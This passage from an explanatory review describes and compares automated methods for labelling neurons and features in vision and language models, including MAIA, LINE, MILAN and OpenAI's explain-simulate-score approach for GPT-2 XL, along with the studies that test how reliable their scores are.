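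*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), by a group that included several of MILAN's developers, introduced MAIA, a vision-language model with tools for finding exemplars, generating images and editing them. For example, MAIA can propose that a unit responds to grass near animals, erase the animals from a picture, check whether the activation falls, and revise its description. Its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts, both on artificial units with known correct descriptions and on units in trained networks.

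Researchers still use agents of this kind. *AnyBottle* (2026) names visual concepts with a version of MAIA that can run up to 25 rounds of experiments before it must give a description and a short label. The experiments make each label expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o, and describing 100 units cost $65 in one network and $116 in another.

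*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. It starts with ten ImageNet labels for a unit, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the labels and their scores and proposes a new one. An image generator then makes five pictures of the new label, and the label's score is the unit's average activation on them. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general label based on the best three, and the program keeps the label with the highest score. For one unit, the loop went from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting".

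Across six networks, LINE's average AUC on the CoSy test was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. MILAN was not in this comparison, and its scores from 2024 are not directly comparable because CLIP-Dissect's score on the same ResNet50 layer differs between the two studies, at 0.95 in the first and 0.87 in the second.

LINE also has an advantage on this test because it chooses labels using images from the same generator that the test uses. With a different generator, LINE's scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found that many common measures barely change even when the set of images counted as showing the concept changes a lot. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that neither of CoSy's measures passes all of that paper's checks. They therefore added a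 correlation-based test that uses no generated images, and LINE again came first overall.

Free text made less difference to LINE than its design might suggest. On average, the language model invented the winning label for only a quarter of the units, and the best label for the rest was already in the ImageNet list. The units were near the end of their networks, where a list of object names is likely to work best. LINE can also find one meaning of a polysemantic unit and miss the others. It needs an image generator that can draw the concept, so it may not work in specialised fields such as medical imaging.

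### Testing labels across all activations

The crowdsourced study of Describe-and-Dissect showed people only images that strongly activated a unit. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead measured how well the presence of the labelled concept in an image correlates with the unit's activation over the whole dataset. A label scores lower if the concept often appears without activating the unit, or if the unit often activates without the concept.

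They first ran an automated comparison, in which SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, judged whether each image showed the concept. These are the correlations for units in a late layer of two ImageNet classifiers:

| Method | Source of the label | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | free text | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| Network Dissection | list | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MAIA | free text | 0.140 | 0.150 |
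| Describe-and-Dissect | free text | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| INVERT | list | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| CLIP-Dissect | list | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| Linear Explanations | list | 0.241 | 0.297 |

MILAN came last on both networks, behind even Network Dissection. Its score on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, is partly unfair. MILAN takes a map of activations as input, but each unit tested there has a single value per image, so the team copied that value to every position. The ResNet-50 result doesn't have this problem, because that network's units have proper maps.

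The top five methods, which did not include MILAN or Network Dissection, went on to a study with human raters. Having people judge all 50,000 images for one label would have cost about $600. The team used SigLIP to select the most informative images and to help correct for the raters' mistakes, since they were wrong about 23% of the time. This cut the cost to $2.16 per label. Three people judged each of 180 images per label, for 100 units in each network.

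Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, 0.21, and the other four scored between 0.10 and 0.15. It normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but here it could use only one concept. It also uses SigLIP to choose its labels, which may have helped it because SigLIP was also used to process the ratings. When the team processed the ratings without SigLIP's judgements, Linear Explanations still led on both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant.

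MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, the two free-text methods, had the lowest averages. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this to uneven quality and to their focus on strongly activating images, which makes their labels too specific. Linear Explanations was the only method in the human study designed to fit a unit's whole range of activations. The study did not include LINE, and LINE's own comparison did not include Linear Explanations, so it is unclear which is better. Even the best correlation was about 0.2, so a single short label accounted for little of the variation in a typical unit's activations.

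## OpenAI's method (2023): what it kept and what it changed

MILAN needed training on about 60,000 human descriptions to label units, and it worked only on images. By 2023, GPT-4 could find patterns in text without special training, so Bills and colleagues prompted it to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They call GPT-2 XL the subject. GPT-4 is both the explainer, which writes a label for a neuron, and the simulator, which uses the label to predict the neuron's activations.

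### Explain, simulate, score

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the explainer works. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the training data through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activations on a single token. They gave these to GPT-4 as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation, along with a few worked examples, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

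In the next step, GPT-4 receives the explanation and some new excerpts, without the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Suppose the explanation of a neuron is "precious metals" and the new text is "They found gold and silver":

| | They | found | gold | and | silver |
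|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ the predicted one, and ā and s̄ their averages, the correlation is:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

The averages are 2.8 and 2.4, so the correlation is 58.4 / √(60.8 × 75.2), or about 0.86. An explanation that mentioned only gold might lead to the predictions 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, which would lower the correlation to 0.75. An explanation can therefore miss one of the two words that activate a neuron and still score fairly well.

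Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts may not activate a neuron at all. The team therefore usually scored an explanation on excerpts chosen half for their high activations and half at random.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes on the method, also describes a more demanding test called ablation scoring. This test replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL is running and measures how much the model's output changes. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the change caused by replacing every activation with the neuron's average. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute. OpenAI also checked that people preferred higher-scoring explanations,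 in case GPT-4 was writing explanations that only GPT-4 could use.

### The three methods side by side

| | Network Dissection (2017) | MILAN (2022) | OpenAI's method (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | all Broden images, with the unit's strongest 0.5% of activations marked | the unit's top 15 images, with the active region marked | the neuron's top 5 excerpts, with an activation for each token |
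| Permitted labels | 1,197 concepts | free text | free text |
| Who writes the label | people write the list, and a program picks from it | a captioning model trained for the task | GPT-4, given a prompt |
| Human data needed | pixel-level labels for every concept | three descriptions each of about 20,000 units | a few worked examples |
| Main test | overlap with labelled pixels (IoU) | similarity to human descriptions (BERTScore) | correlation between predicted and real activations |

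OpenAI's method kept MILAN's approach of having a model write one free-text label for a unit from its exemplars. It applied this to text instead of images, replaced a captioning model trained for the task with a general-purpose language model, and added simulation.

OpenAI's blog post presents the method as a replacement for manual inspection and doesn't mention Network Dissection or MILAN. The paper's list of contributions credits William Saunders with the first version of simulation and scoring. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) call OpenAI's way of writing explanations similar to MILAN's. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) group the two methods together in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. These comparisons don't show that the OpenAI team built on MILAN.

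*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen et al., 2025) shows that the simulation score and Network Dissection's IoU both compare how strongly a unit fires on each input with how far the labelled concept is present in that input. IoU reduces both to yes or no and measures their overlap, while the simulation score correlates the graded values. In the example above, if any value above 0 counts as firing, "precious metals" has an IoU of 1 and "gold" has an IoU of 0.5.

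MILAN's main evaluation had dropped this comparison. BERTScore measures how closely a description resembles what people wrote about the same exemplars, so a description can score well even if the unit often fires on other things. Oikarinen et al. object that this kind of test assumes that each unit has one correct description and that someone has found it. They doubt this holds for many real units, which may be polysemantic or respond to visual patterns that have no name.

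The choice of test can change which method scores higher. MILAN beat Network Dissection on BERTScore, but Oikarinen and Weng found the opposite when they applied simulation to images, with SigLIP as the simulator. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average correlation was 0.204 for Network Dissection's labels and 0.156 for MILAN's.

Network Dissection's IoU score relies on human annotators to decide whether a concept is present, whereas OpenAI's simulation score relies on GPT-4. A low simulation score can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong or that the simulator misapplied it. A high score can also be misleading, because the same model is both explainer and simulator and may make the same mistake in both roles. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different models for the two roles.

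### What the top exemplars leave out

All three methods focus on a unit's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a unit's effect these activations account for. They set each unit in a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a unit most (the number MILAN uses) accounted for 0.26% of its total effect. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

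Weaker activations can also have a different meaning. One unit in the same network responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals.

OpenAI's method gives the explainer only five of 60,000 excerpts, a smaller share than 15 of 50,000 images. Neurons in a language model may spread their effects differently, so the percentages from ResNet-50 don't apply directly. But an explanation written from five top excerpts is at best a hypothesis about the rest of the neuron's activations.

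### Results for GPT-2 XL

More than 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations scored at least 0.8. OpenAI interprets a score this high as GPT-4's judgement that the explanation covers most of what the neuron does when it fires strongly. Huang and colleagues put the number of explanations that scored this high at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting.

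Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on 480 neurons, ten chosen at random from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. GPT-4's explanations had an average score of 0.12, although the simulator was a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The researchers also tried simpler prompts, such as plain excerpts followed by a list of the tokens that strongly activated the neuron. These prompts improved GPT-3.5's explanations but did not significantly change the scores of GPT-4's.

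A poor score can have several causes. The explainer is one, because more capable explainers scored higher and people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. Simulators also improved with size but remained worse than people. Some neurons may have no short explanation. To study the explainer on its own, the OpenAI team created "neuron puzzles", artificial patterns of activations with a known correct explanation.

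OpenAI raised scores by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. Training a subject model with a different activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation, also raised scores. However, scores were lower in later layers and dropped sharply in larger subject models. This is a serious problem because the method was meant for networks too large to inspect by hand.

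### Searching for directions that are easier to explain

If a neuron is polysemantic, a better explainer may not help much. The OpenAI team therefore also looked for directions, meaning weighted mixtures of a layer's neurons, that were easier to explain. As Atkinson and Feucht describe, the search starts from a random direction. GPT-4 explains the direction and predicts its activations. The program then adjusts the weights so that the direction's real activations match the predictions more closely. GPT-4 explains the adjusted direction, and the cycle repeats.

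In layer 10, the directions found this way had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 98.5% of the neurons the team had explained scored below 0.718.

This doesn't contradict the rotation experiment, which compared single units only with random mixtures. OpenAI searched for good mixtures. The two studies also used different networks and measures.

Part of the gap between 0.718 and 0.147 comes from the search, because the program can change a direction to fit its explanation but can't change a neuron. The result shows that a layer contains directions with high-scoring explanations, but not whether GPT-2 XL uses those directions in its computations.

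### Testing the best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 explanations chosen at random from those that scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each in a sentence. The neuron fired on 64% of them, a precision of 0.64. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for strings that made the neuron fire, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the explanation. Half of them did, a recall of 0.50. (What Zhou and colleagues called precision in 2014 corresponds to recall here.)

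The explanation of one neuron was "years, specifically four-digit years". The neuron fired on "1959" in a sentence about Castro but not on "2003" in a sentence about re-entry. It also fired in a sentence about revamping a website.

The recall test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, while GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the strongest activations. The low precision is harder to excuse, because the things an explanation names should at least activate the neuron, and on average more than a third of them didn't.

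Huang and colleagues show how such mistakes can go unnoticed by imagining a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score uses ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the explanation predicts them well. The mistake shows up only if an excerpt mentions 2001. If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of finding at least one among the five random excerpts is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the wrong explanation can get a perfect score unless a top excerpt happens to mention 2001.

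Free-text explanations can also be vague or ambiguous. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and many are phrased like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Network Dissection's labels are less ambiguous because the marked pixels in Broden show what counts as an example of each concept. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be better for writing explanations.

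They also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that GPT-2 XL uses. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. They replaced the activations of some neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is". If these neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. Other tasks involved converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capital cities.

On most tasks, neurons selected by their explanations and scores had about as much effect as the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons had more effect than random ones only for numbers. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had far more effect, but the researchers selected these using activations on the test inputs themselves. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

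OpenAI acknowledged that its explanations describe when a neuron fires but not what effect the firing has. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might cause the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might be used to count sentences.

### Which scores detect a bad label

A good score should fall when a label becomes too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen et al. check for this in two ways, starting with a unit and a list of the inputs that contain the concept it responds to. First, they remove a random half of the list, as if the label were too narrow. Second, they add random inputs to the original list until it is twice as long, as if the label were too broad.

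Only 5 of the 18 measures tested passed both checks: IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Correlation failed when computed on a mixture of top and random inputs, the kind of sampling OpenAI used. This correlation fell for 88% of units when the label became too narrow, but for only 60% when the label became too broad. Ordinary correlation fell for more than 99% in both cases.

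If a unit fires on cats and dogs but has the label "animal", the label looks perfect on top exemplars because every image that activates the unit shows an animal. The mistake appears only on images of other animals, such as bears or flamingos, which don't activate it. Choosing half the sample for its high activations leaves less room for such images. This fits what Huang and colleagues found. The OpenAI team had also seen signs of the problem, and their paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the explanations were too broad.

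In another test, Oikarinen et al. measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, mostly using output units whose correct labels are known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ordinary correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, and correlation computed with OpenAI's kind of sampling 0.66.

The weakness is therefore in the choice of excerpts, not in the idea of predicting activations. Random sampling would avoid this weakness but needs many more excerpts, and GPT-4 has to process each one again for every new explanation. Oikarinen and Weng could use 10,000 images because SigLIP processes each image only once.

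### Methods since 2023

Much of the later work explains the features of sparse autoencoders, which are directions in a layer, instead of single neurons. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) showed the explainer 40 excerpts from across a feature's activation range and estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200. They also made scoring cheaper by asking a language model whether a whole excerpt activates the feature, instead of having it predict a value for every token. For polysemantic neurons, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, wrote a separate description of each meaning and revised it using its simulation score. They found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in two smaller models, though they studied only the neurons that fired most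 often. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), including MILAN co-developer Jacob Andreas, trained Llama 3.1 8B to describe its own features. Like MILAN, the model learned from existing descriptions, but these were produced by an automated procedure. Its descriptions of features it had not seen in training had an average simulation score of 0.45, slightly above the 0.43 of the existing descriptions.
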